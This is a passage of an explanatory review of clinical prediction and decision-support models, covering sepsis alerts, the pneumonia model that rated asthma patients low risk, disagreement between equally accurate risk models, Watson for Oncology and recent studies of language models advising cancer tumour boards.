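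Retraining a model becomes harder once its alerts are live. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) point out that an alert may lead clinicians to treat a patient who would never have developed sepsis. The treatment then enters the record, and the next version of the model is trained on it.

It is also unclear how much retraining on local data improves version 2. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had retrained the model, so the study cannot show how the standard version would have performed. Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version and found an AUROC of 0.86 per stay, which is within the range of the retrained versions. Dutta and colleagues found 0.89 with retraining, but they studied different patients and chose each patient's score differently. A hospital could find out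 how much retraining helps by running both versions silently on the same patients.

### Why Sepsis Watch travelled better

Another system did well at new hospitals without retraining. Duke University in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch, a neural network, from patient records from 2014 and 2015, and has used it since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROCs at the four departments were 0.906, 0.919, 0.928 and 0.960. At Duke, the AUROC had been 0.88 on patients held back from training and 0.94 on patients from a later period.

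The same threshold also gave fairly similar results across hospitals. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports results for a range of thresholds. At 0.6, the model caught 82% to 91% of cases at the four sites, and 13% to 20% of its alerts were correct.

Valan and colleagues emphasise the diversity of Duke's training data, in which about 30% of patients were Black. The model worked about equally well for Black and white patients in Ohio. The diversity of the data may help to explain that result, but it does not show why the model worked at new hospitals.

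The setting is a more likely reason. The test covered only patients who came through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours, and the Epic model performs best in that setting. At Mass General Brigham, its AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal results. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports a similar contrast within one hospital, where 95% of the clinical measurements studied were associated with sepsis in the emergency department but only 38% in intensive care. An emergency department may therefore have more in common with one in another state than with the intensive care unit in its own hospital.

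The definition of sepsis probably helped as well. Valan and colleagues used one that Duke researchers had developed earlier, which avoided the kind of mismatch that lowered version 1's results at Michigan. This definition requires two signs of inflammation, a blood culture and evidence of organ damage, so it is similar to SEP-1, the definition under which the Epic model reached 0.94. Valan and colleagues also left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival.

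No one has directly tested any of these explanations. Valan and colleagues did not run the Epic model on the same patients, and all four departments belong to one health system. Several of the researchers work at Duke, which developed the model they tested, and developers' own tests of the Leeds program also gave better results than independent tests did.

Even when a model ranks patients well everywhere, each site must decide which alert threshold to use. If Summa Health wanted one in five alerts to be correct at each site, Sepsis Watch would catch 76% of sepsis cases in the main hospital's emergency department, but only 27% at the stand-alone department with the AUROC of 0.960, where about 1% of patients had sepsis.

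## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

A model that predicts an outcome well in local validation can still give dangerous advice, because doctors who act on a prediction may withdraw the care that made it true. The best-known example comes from the 1990s, when researchers in Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment costs less, and most patients with mild pneumonia find it more comfortable.

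### Eight models with nearly the same accuracy

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models. The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia as inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% died in hospital. The researchers built each model on 9,847 patients, using up to 46 facts such as age, breathing rate and blood test results, and tested it on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression, a neural network, a set of if-then rules and a method that looked up the 400 most similar past patients.

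The researchers took the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many died. When they selected about 30% of patients this way, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died. When they selected between 10% and 60%, the share who died differed by at most one percentage point among the eight models.

As in the tests of the Leeds program, overall accuracy was a poor guide. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the team built the if-then rules. Clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients the model rated low risk. The most accurate set of rules was right for 89.9% of patients, but 9.8% of those it rated low risk died. A stricter set met the clinicians' goal, with 15 deaths among 1,521 low-risk patients, but its overall accuracy was 44.6%.

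### The asthma rule

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, returned to it two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper reports that the rule-based method had learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Doctors believe the opposite, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real, though, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

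Caruana and colleagues state this explanation without testing it, and the 46 facts about each patient do not include whether the patient went to intensive care. In slides from a 2017 talk, Caruana adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Doctors may also have admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia, which would lower the death rate among those in the hospital data. These data do not show how much each explanation contributes, which matters when deciding whom to treat at home. A patient who comes in early may be safer at home too, but one who survived because of intensive care would not be.

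Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the team judged neural networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. They could also have corrected the asthma error in a neural network, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried about similar errors that they couldn't see. For example, if hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a neural network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk.

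### A correct prediction and a bad reason to send someone home

An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Take 1,000 patients with asthma and 1,000 without, all with similar pneumonia.

| | Deaths if all stay in hospital | Deaths if all go home |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with asthma | 10 (1%) | 80 (8%) |
| 1,000 patients without asthma | 20 (2%) | 25 (2.5%) |

A model built on hospital records learns the risks in the middle column, 1% for asthma patients and 2% for the others, and tests on new hospital patients confirm both figures. A hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 1.5%. That includes the asthma patients, and 80 of them die instead of 10. The other patients stay, and 20 die, as before. Total deaths rise from 30 to 100. Sending home the patients without asthma instead would have led to only five more deaths than before.

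The model estimates the chance of death given a patient's findings *and the care that such patients received in the past*. The hospital used this estimate to decide whom to admit, but that decision depends on the treatment effect, which is the difference between a patient's risk at home and in hospital. In the example, this difference is seven percentage points for asthma patients and half a point for the others. The model cannot estimate it because everyone in its data was in hospital.

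The Pittsburgh researchers knew this. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that their model had actually learned to predict the risk of dying in hospital. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption they needed, which was that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. If the proposed explanation for the asthma rule is correct, this assumption fails for patients with asthma.

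In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to forecast what will happen under usual care and does not intend to change that care.

### When a harmful model still looks accurate

In the asthma example, a hospital that kept checking its model would eventually notice that patients it had rated low risk were dying. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a common check would show nothing wrong.

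A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing, and treats only patients with a good predicted chance of survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy and they were the patients the treatment was helping.

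Suppose each group has 500 patients, and radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours but doesn't change it for those with slow-growing ones.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.60 |
| With the model, only slow-growing tumours treated | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.71 |

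When a model sorts patients into only two groups, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here, the predicted outcome is survival. Before the change, the slow-growing group contained 300 of the 500 survivors and the fast-growing group contained 300 of the 500 patients who died, so sensitivity and specificity were both 60%. Afterwards, sensitivity is 75% (300 of 400 survivors) and specificity is 67% (400 of 600 deaths). The model now separates patients who survive from those who die more accurately because its use caused 100 more patients to die within six months.

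A falling AUROC can also be good news. If doctors treat the patients a model flags and the treatment works, fewer of them have the bad outcome, and the model appears to get worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what each change in AUROC means in a simple setting, where the model has one yes-or-no input and the site previously treated either everyone or nobody.

| Whom doctors treat once the model is in use | Earlier practice | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
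|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row and the pneumonia example in the second. In the pneumonia example, the AUROC would fall from 0.58 to 0.34. A hospital therefore cannot interpret a change in AUROC without knowing which patients it treated before.

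A calibration check would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survive. But a model also loses calibration when it improves outcomes by changing treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients whom the treatment does not affect. Recalibration could also hide the harm. If the hospital updated the model to predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the predictions would match the outcomes again, and the hospital would have even less reason to offer these patients radiotherapy.

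Real models use many inputs, and doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table does not apply directly to most hospitals. In simulations of the same simple setting with ordinary treatment effects, the AUROC of harmful models still sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

### Equally accurate models can disagree about one patient

A risk figure can also mislead when nobody changes the treatment. Cooper and colleagues compared five of their models and found that they had similar error rates but were often wrong about different patients. When each model selected the 30% of patients it rated most likely to survive, the five selections together included 31 patients who died. Only one of the 31 appeared in all five selections, and 12 appeared in just one.

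Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) showed the same problem on a much larger scale in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*. They used the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 general practices in England to compare 19 models of the ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke. All had an AUROC (called the "C statistic" in the study) of about 0.87. Yet when QRISK3, an established British risk score, gave patients a risk of about 10%, one random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) gave them risks of 2.9% to 9.2%, and one neural network gave them 2.4% to 7.2%. QRISK3 put 223,815 patients above a treatment threshold of 7.5%, and 57.8% of them would fall below it with another model.

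Part of this gap comes from a known mistake. Many patients leave a practice within ten years, and several of the models counted them as having stayed healthy, which made the predicted risks too low. QRISK3 allows for these departures, so the 57.8% overstates how much equally sound models would disagree. When the researchers removed the patients who had left early, the predicted risks changed, but the models still varied about as much as before. Even the same type of model gave different risks when the researchers built it with different software.

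Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, asked whether more data would remove the disagreement. They used many models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was cancerous for the same 100 patients in Leuven, Belgium. They varied the type of model and its settings, how they measured the tumour and handled missing results, and whether the training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. This gave 594 ways to build a model. They applied each to 100 random samples of training patients, producing 59,400 models, and then repeated the process with larger samples.

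| What varied between models | Patients used to build each model | Average spread of one patient's predicted risk | Models that disagreed with the majority about one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of patients | 400 | 22 points | 6% |
| Only the sample of patients | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% |
| Sample, method, measurements and hospital | 400 | 46 points | 12% |
| Sample, method, measurements and hospital | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% |

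The spread is the width, in percentage points, of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks. The last column shows how often a model's prediction fell on the opposite side of a 10% threshold from most of the others. Larger samples nearly removed the differences due to chance but did little to reduce those due to the researchers' choices. For one patient, the predictions ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, although the average AUROC was 0.93.

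These figures include some models that no hospital should use. With 10,000 patients, the AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models would have led to worse decisions than having no model. A comparison limited to good models would probably show less disagreement. But every model used the same six facts about each patient, and models built on different facts could disagree more. The larger samples consisted of artificial patients that the researchers generated from real records.

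### What a single risk figure means

Suppose a model gives a woman with an ovarian tumour a 12% risk of cancer. If the model is well calibrated at her hospital, about 12 of every 100 patients there with that score have cancer. That gives her doctor good reason to take the result seriously, and the estimate is still correct if her tumour turns out to be harmless.

The 12% depends on which facts the model uses, so the doctor cannot infer that it is a fixed property of this woman. She belongs to many groups, such as women of her age, women with tumours of that size and women with her blood results. Each group has its own rate of cancer, and a model that uses other facts places her in another group. The doctor also cannot tell from the figure whether another good model would put her above or below the threshold. The doctor should be most cautious when the figure is close to the threshold, where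 a small difference between models changes the advice. Li, Sperrin and colleagues found that models generally agreed about low-risk patients and disagreed most about those at high risk.

A prediction about the future, such as a patient's risk of death from pneumonia, also applies only if the patient receives the same care as past patients. A doctor who plans to treat the patient differently cannot rely on it.

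Barreñada and colleagues conclude that a model's output should inform the conversation between doctor and patient but not dictate the decision. Two models can lead to equally good results across a hospital while recommending surgery for somewhat different women, and using either can be better than using neither.

### Would readable models, uncertainty ranges or causal models help?

Caruana and colleagues argue for models that experts can read and edit. Theirs, a type of generalised additive model, adds up separate contributions from each fact, plus a few from pairs of facts:

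logit(risk) = baseline + contribution of age + contribution of asthma + … + contribution of age and cancer together + …

An expert can view each contribution as a graph and delete or redraw it. On the pneumonia data, this model reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), so it was readable without being less accurate. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the original team missed both patterns because the rule-based method produced no rules about chest pain.

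Editing the model prevents some errors but does not supply the missing information. In the invented pneumonia example, an asthma patient's predicted risk of 1% has a logit of −4.6. If asthma contributes −0.7 of that, deleting its contribution gives −3.9, or a risk of about 2%. This is above the 1.5% threshold, so the patient stays in hospital. But the true risk at home is 8%, and an expert would need evidence from elsewhere to correct the prediction to that figure.

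Experts also have to recognise a pattern as suspicious. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew. In the radiotherapy example, the model learned that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, a true pattern that any cancer specialist would accept. A model can also be too large for anyone to check carefully. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, with more than 4,000 contributions.

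A separate problem is that most models give a single figure with no range around it. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that models should report the uncertainty of each prediction. Ensor, one of Riley's co-authors, gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 25% whose true risk could lie anywhere from 0% to 82.5%. HealthManagement.org's *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk* explains another approach, which expresses the uncertainty as a number of similar patients. For instance, a prediction might be only as reliable as an average over a handful of people. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model could withhold its prediction when this number is below ten.

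Such ranges usually cover only the uncertainty from a limited sample. In the ovarian cancer study, that uncertainty shrank to four percentage points with 10,000 patients, while the full spread was still 39 points. A narrow range may therefore give a doctor false confidence. A range would not help the asthma patients, because a model with enough hospital data could estimate their risk at 1% with a very narrow range, which would make sending them home look safer.

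The best remedy for the asthma problem is a causal model, which estimates a patient's risk separately under each treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models. The models need data on similar patients who received different care, and researchers must know enough about why doctors chose that care to make a fair comparison. If doctors sent home only patients who looked well, and the records don't show who looked well, home treatment will seem safer than it is. No method could have estimated the risk of home treatment from the Pittsburgh data alone, because they included no patients treated at home. Cooper and colleagues planned to use a second dataset that included patients treated at home and in hospital.

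They also explained that the ideal data will probably never exist, because researchers would have to assign seriously ill patients to home treatment at random, which would be unethical. They proposed randomising the doctors instead, giving only some of them access to the model, and then comparing how many patients each group treated at home and how those patients fared. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the same kind of trial. Researchers would still need to look separately at groups such as people with asthma, who may be too few to give a clear answer.

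## Cancer treatment advice and the hospital's own options

The sepsis and pneumonia models estimate a risk and leave the treatment to the doctor. Other systems recommend treatments, and some of the best-known do so for cancer. In many hospitals, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists meet regularly as a *tumour board* to decide how to treat each cancer patient. The board usually starts from a national guideline, but guidelines often allow several treatments, which may include some that the hospital cannot supply or the patient cannot tolerate.

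### Watson for Oncology

In the 2010s the best-known system of this kind was Watson for Oncology, which IBM trained with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. According to *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019), Watson took its possible treatments from Memorial Sloan Kettering's database and the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. It ranked them with a scoring method that IBM kept secret and that reflected thousands of cases from the New York hospital. A doctor entered the patient's details, and Watson sorted the treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

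Hospitals tested Watson by comparing its advice with their own doctors' decisions. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) lists several early results alongside its own, and *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* adds one from Shanghai.

| Where | Cancer | Patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
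| Memorial Sloan Kettering, United States | Breast, not metastatic | 103 | Over 90% |
| Manipal Hospitals, India | Breast | 638 | 90% |
| Thailand | Colorectal, lung, breast and stomach | 211 | 83% |
| Ruijin Hospital, China | Colorectal | 250 | 91% |
| Gil Medical Center, South Korea | Colorectal | 69 | 87% |
| Gil Medical Center, South Korea | Advanced stomach | 65 | 88% |

Agreement varied a lot between cancers. In Thailand it was 91% for lung cancer and 76% for breast cancer. A Chinese study of stomach cancer, published only as an abstract, found 21.8%. Reports of the same work also differ slightly. For example, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* gives 93% for breast cancer in India.

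The two Korean figures use a generous definition of agreement, which counts any treatment that Watson listed as "recommended" or "for consideration". If only "recommended" treatments count, agreement falls to 46.4% for colorectal cancer and 41.5% for stomach cancer. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026) criticises earlier Watson studies of colorectal cancer for using the generous definition. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, also used it when they pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients.

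Both Korean studies took place at the same hospital in Incheon, with patients from 2016 and 2017. In the colorectal study, the board reached its decisions independently of Watson. For the other study, Choi and colleagues write in one passage that the board had already made its recommendations, but in another that it consulted Watson's advice before deciding. Seeing that advice first could have raised the agreement between the board and Watson.

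### Why Watson and the boards disagreed

Choi and colleagues recorded a reason for each of the 38 stomach cancer patients for whom the board did not choose a "recommended" treatment.

| Reason for the disagreement | Patients |
|---|---|
| After surgery, the board chose the drug S-1 alone, and Watson recommended two drugs or chemotherapy with radiotherapy | 19 |
| For metastatic cancer with the HER2 marker, the board chose a different drug combination | 11 |
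| The patient refused an uninsured drug because of its cost | 3 |
| The patient wanted to join a clinical trial | 3 |
| Watson did not take account of the patient's medical history | 2 |

National practice explains the largest group. S-1 is a standard drug for stomach cancer in Korea, but American doctors do not routinely use it, and it was not among the treatments Watson could recommend. Nine of the 19 patients were older or had a complicated medical history, and the board may have chosen S-1 to spare them a harsher treatment. That would not explain why it also chose S-1 for younger patients in good condition.

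Insurance partly explains the second group, because Korea's national health insurance did not cover several combinations that Watson recommended for HER2 patients. The count of 11 is doubtful, because the article's description of the patients lists only nine with HER2 in the whole study.

Cost was the main reason for disagreement in a Chinese review of breast and lung cancer, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, while regional guidelines often explained the differences in Thailand. Cost can also keep patients from getting a treatment that Watson and the board agree on. Kim and colleagues report that both recommended regorafenib for advanced rectal cancer, but some patients received older chemotherapy because regorafenib was expensive and public insurance did not cover it.

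Watson took some account of age by not recommending oxaliplatin, a drug that can damage nerves, for patients over 70. Agreement in the colorectal study did not differ significantly between patients above and below that age, but the study had 69 patients and could have missed a real difference.

Plain error is the hardest cause to count because neither Korean study asked independent experts which side was right. The case that seems most likely to be an error involved a patient whose stomach cancer had returned after responding well to FOLFOX (fluorouracil, folinic acid and oxaliplatin). The board chose FOLFOX again, but Watson recommended two other drugs. Kim and colleagues found that, for colorectal cancer, Watson tended to favour older treatments over some newer combinations that doctors often use.

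The American guideline cannot explain most of the colorectal disagreements. The Korean board's decisions followed it for 97.1% of patients, and Watson's advice followed it for 88.4% or 92.8% (the article gives both figures). In many disagreements, therefore, the guideline allowed both treatments.

IBM later withdrew Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell its Watson Health division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

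### Tumour boards also disagree with each other

Agreement with a board is an imperfect measure of a system's advice because the board can be wrong. Kim and colleagues give an example in which Watson may have been right to disagree. Some patients with stage II colon cancer have tumours with a genetic feature called high microsatellite instability, and several studies found that fluorouracil-based chemotherapy after surgery does not help them. Many doctors still give it if the patient has other risk factors. Watson recommended observation, which would count against it in a comparison with those doctors.

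Boards also differ from one another. Soff, Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations*, sent the same invented patients to 314 certified bowel cancer centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 107 answered the questions about chemotherapy. For a fit 68-year-old whose stage II colon cancer had reached the outer surface of the bowel, 33% of centres chose no chemotherapy, 28% a single drug and 39% a combination with oxaliplatin.

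These figures put a limit on the agreement that any system could reach. If it always recommended the most popular option for this patient, it would match only 39% of the centres. Two centres picked at random would agree with each other about as rarely:

0.33² + 0.28² + 0.39² = 0.34, or 34%.

The centres hardly differed where the evidence was clear. For a patient with a small, early rectal cancer, 98% chose no chemotherapy, as the guideline advises. A system's agreement rate therefore depends heavily on how many test patients have an obvious treatment. Only about a third of the answers came from a board meeting. A coordinator or deputy answered for the other centres, but Soff and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two groups.

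None of these comparisons shows whether patients live longer or suffer fewer side effects when doctors follow the system. Comparing the system's advice with the board's choices is still useful for finding cases worth discussing, especially if the hospital records why its board chose something else.

### Nine language models and 2,005 cancer decisions

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models released between June 2025 and April 2026. Four were closed models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The other five, whose developers had published the weights, were Qwen 3.6-Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and Minimax M2.7.

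The first part of the test measured how well the models followed guidelines. The researchers used software, including another language model, to turn 69 NCCN guidelines into 1,586 questions. Each question described a patient at one point in a guideline and asked for the next step. A program with fixed rules then compared each model's answers with the guideline's. The table leaves out three questions of a rare type.

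| What the model had to do | Questions | Best model's score | Questions no model answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between treatments the guideline allows | 920 | 50% | 22% |
| Notice that a fact is missing and ask for it | 348 | 24% | 47% |
| Ask for the evidence that would settle which pathway applies | 69 | 45% | 35% |
| Choose the right pathway at the start | 110 | 19% | 65% |
| Move the patient to another section of the guideline | 136 | 14% | 77% |

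The second part used 419 published case reports of advanced or recurrent colorectal cancer. The model read each case and recommended drugs, and the program compared those drugs with the treatment the patient had received.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the guideline questions, with 37.2% correct, and GLM-5.1 did best on the cases, with 33.8%. For 36% of the guideline questions and 66% of the cases, or 42.1% of the test overall, no model gave a correct answer. A doctor who consulted all nine models and always knew which to believe would therefore get a correct answer to only 57.9% of the questions.

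According to Zhang and colleagues, the models all have difficulty deciding which set of rules applies to a patient. For example, if a woman with breast cancer develops tumours in her brain, her doctor must turn from the section on drug treatment to the one on brain tumours. The models were much better at choosing a treatment once they were in the right section. Zhang and colleagues think more training data is unlikely to solve this problem, and propose that hospitals use systems that recognise such cases and pass them to a clinician.

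The models also differed in caution. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went ahead too early on about 21% of the guideline questions, either by acting when the answer key called for more information or by choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. The other seven models did so on 4% to 8% of the questions.

The 42.1% is not an error rate for ordinary cancer care, because case reports tend to describe unusual patients and experimental treatments. A model could therefore recommend a sound standard treatment and still get no credit. The paper also describes its largest group of guideline questions in one place as requiring the model to choose between permitted treatments, and in another as requiring it to ask for more information first. If the second description is right, some answers the program marked wrong may have been reasonable choices.

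Two oncologists checked the answer key for 80 of the questions that no model had solved, and both judged it wrong for only two. But only three of the 80 came from the case reports. The scores also depend on the form of the test. Bergamaschi and colleagues asked Gemini models for whole treatment plans, and the models earned the top mark on at least 72% of them. The models Zhang tested had to answer in one step and could not use tools to look anything up. Newer models, or the same ones given the right guideline, may do better.

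### Do language models follow guidelines too closely?

*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026), a review of 29 publications, reports that language models agreed with ordinary tumour boards in 62% to 76% of cases. It also describes a common error, "guideline over-adherence", in which a model recommends the guideline's treatment but ignores a reason the patient should not have it. The studies it cites for this claim support only part of it.

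The main study, *Stage II colon cancer* (Birsin, Jeral and colleagues, 2025), compared ChatGPT-5's recommendations with a tumour board's for 179 patients after surgery. The options were observation, a single drug or a combination with oxaliplatin. ChatGPT and the board agreed in 70.4% of cases, and when they disagreed, ChatGPT usually proposed more treatment. Agreement was lower for patients aged 70 or over, those with several risk factors, and frailer patients who could look after themselves but not work.

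When Birsin and colleagues reduced the choice to chemotherapy or none, agreement rose to 91.1%. Much of that rise comes from having fewer options. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The published kappas are 0.542 for three options and 0.719 for two. These imply that chance alone would give about 35% agreement with three options and 68% with two. ChatGPT did better than chance both times, but the increase in agreement from 70.4% to 91.1% exaggerates its improvement because chance agreement also increased.

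The board had good reason to be cautious about chemotherapy for older patients. *Management of Elderly Colorectal Cancer Patients* cites a meta-analysis of 426 patients aged 70 or over with stage II disease, in which chemotherapy after surgery did not significantly improve survival, though the evidence was weak. *Adjuvant chemotherapy in elderly colon cancer patients* (2026) adds that oxaliplatin causes more side effects in older patients and does not consistently improve their survival compared with a single drug.

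Still, this is not clear evidence of over-adherence. Guidelines leave much of the choice open in stage II colon cancer, as the German centres showed, so a model that proposes more treatment is not necessarily following them more closely. Liu, Wang and He also report that ChatGPT's tendency to add treatment was strongest in younger, healthier patients, which fits poorly with the idea that it ignored frailty.

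They also cite a Greek study as evidence that AI recommends more aggressive treatment than boards do, although the researchers do not report which side proposed more treatment. In *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology*, Pergialiotis, Thomakos and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT-5 to follow European guidelines strictly and compared its advice with a board's for 599 women. The two had major disagreements in 6.8% to 10.5% of cases, depending on the type of treatment. Disagreement was more common when the cancer had returned, and frailty had no clear effect.

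Results from a Turkish hospital also give little reason to blame the guideline. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, Gemini 2.5 had a full American guideline in its prompt and chose the same type of treatment as the board for 85.0% of 300 patients. MedGemma, a smaller medical model without the guideline, did so for 70.3%. Senior board members rated 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations and 62.3% of MedGemma's as safe, without knowing which model wrote them. Only MedGemma agreed with the board less often when patients were frail, and it matched the board in just 39% of the cases where the board chose to watch and wait. The two models differ in much more than the guideline, so the study cannot show how much the guideline helped.

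Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that models overlook contraindications. In 6.0% of the colorectal cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended at least one drug that the answer key explicitly ruled out. That was the highest rate among the nine models, although Claude also scored best on the guideline questions.

### When two facts rule out the first choice

An invented patient, a 68-year-old woman weighing 50 kg, has just had surgery for stage III colon cancer. A common first choice is CAPOX, which combines capecitabine tablets with oxaliplatin given by drip. For example, the hospital described in *Longitudinal Changes in Nutritional, Inflammatory, and CT-Derived Body Composition Markers* offers CAPOX or FOLFOX to stage III patients under 70 and prefers a single oral drug for those 70 or older.

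Suppose her hospital has run out of oxaliplatin and her kidneys work poorly. The hospital's protocol forbids capecitabine when creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is below 30 ml per minute. Below that level, it allows fluorouracil with folinic acid, which patients receive by drip, and oxaliplatin at a reduced dose.

Her record contains a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dl, which is only moderately raised. The usual Cockcroft–Gault formula for women gives

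clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine) = 0.85 × 72 × 50 / (72 × 1.5) = 28 ml per minute.

A 50-year-old man who weighs 80 kg and has the same creatinine level would have a clearance of 67 and could take capecitabine. The system therefore needs her age, sex and weight as well as the blood result. It could not determine from a note of "chronic kidney disease" whether her clearance is above or below 30.

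| What the system knows besides her cancer | Its advice | Can she have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | CAPOX | No, for both reasons |
| Her kidney function and the protocol's limits | FOLFOX with less oxaliplatin | No, the hospital has no oxaliplatin |
| The hospital's drug stock | Capecitabine alone | No, her kidneys are too weak |
| All of these | Fluorouracil with folinic acid | Yes |

The case in the third row is the most dangerous. If the system recommended oxaliplatin, someone at the pharmacy would notice that it was unavailable. But capecitabine is in stock, so a system given information only about the shortage would replace a treatment she cannot get with one that could seriously harm her.

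The creatinine level is usually in the laboratory system, the stock in the pharmacy system and the kidney limit in the protocol. The stock list needs a date. Her doctors may prefer to wait if oxaliplatin will arrive next week, or to refer her if another hospital can supply it. She may also have a preference, since fluorouracil means regular visits for a drip.

Published tests of AI cancer treatment advice have often left out what the hospital can offer. Pergialiotis and colleagues told ChatGPT about each woman's other illnesses and earlier treatments, but acknowledge that it could not consider the hospital's resources or the patient's wishes. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* describes a fuller patient summary that included preferences, but its list of what the summary contained does not mention the drugs the hospital could supply.

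The right alternative must also be among the system's options. The Korean board used S-1 for some patients with recurrent stomach cancer who were old or frail or had kidney disease. Watson could not have recommended it for them, whatever details the doctor entered, because the drug was not one of its options.

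## Choosing antibiotics by local resistance and patient history

Doctors usually have to treat a serious infection before they know which bacterium is causing it. The laboratory tries to grow bacteria from the patient's blood, urine or another sample (a *culture*) and then tests which drugs stop them. That takes a day or more, and a very ill patient cannot wait. Doctors call the treatment they give in the meantime *empiric*.

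A standard antibiotic may fail if the bacteria are resistant to it. A broad-spectrum antibiotic works against more kinds of bacteria, but even a short course raises the patient's risk of side effects, a later resistant infection and severe diarrhoea caused by the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The right choice depends on how likely resistance is, which varies between hospitals and between patients.

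### The antibiogram and the local guide

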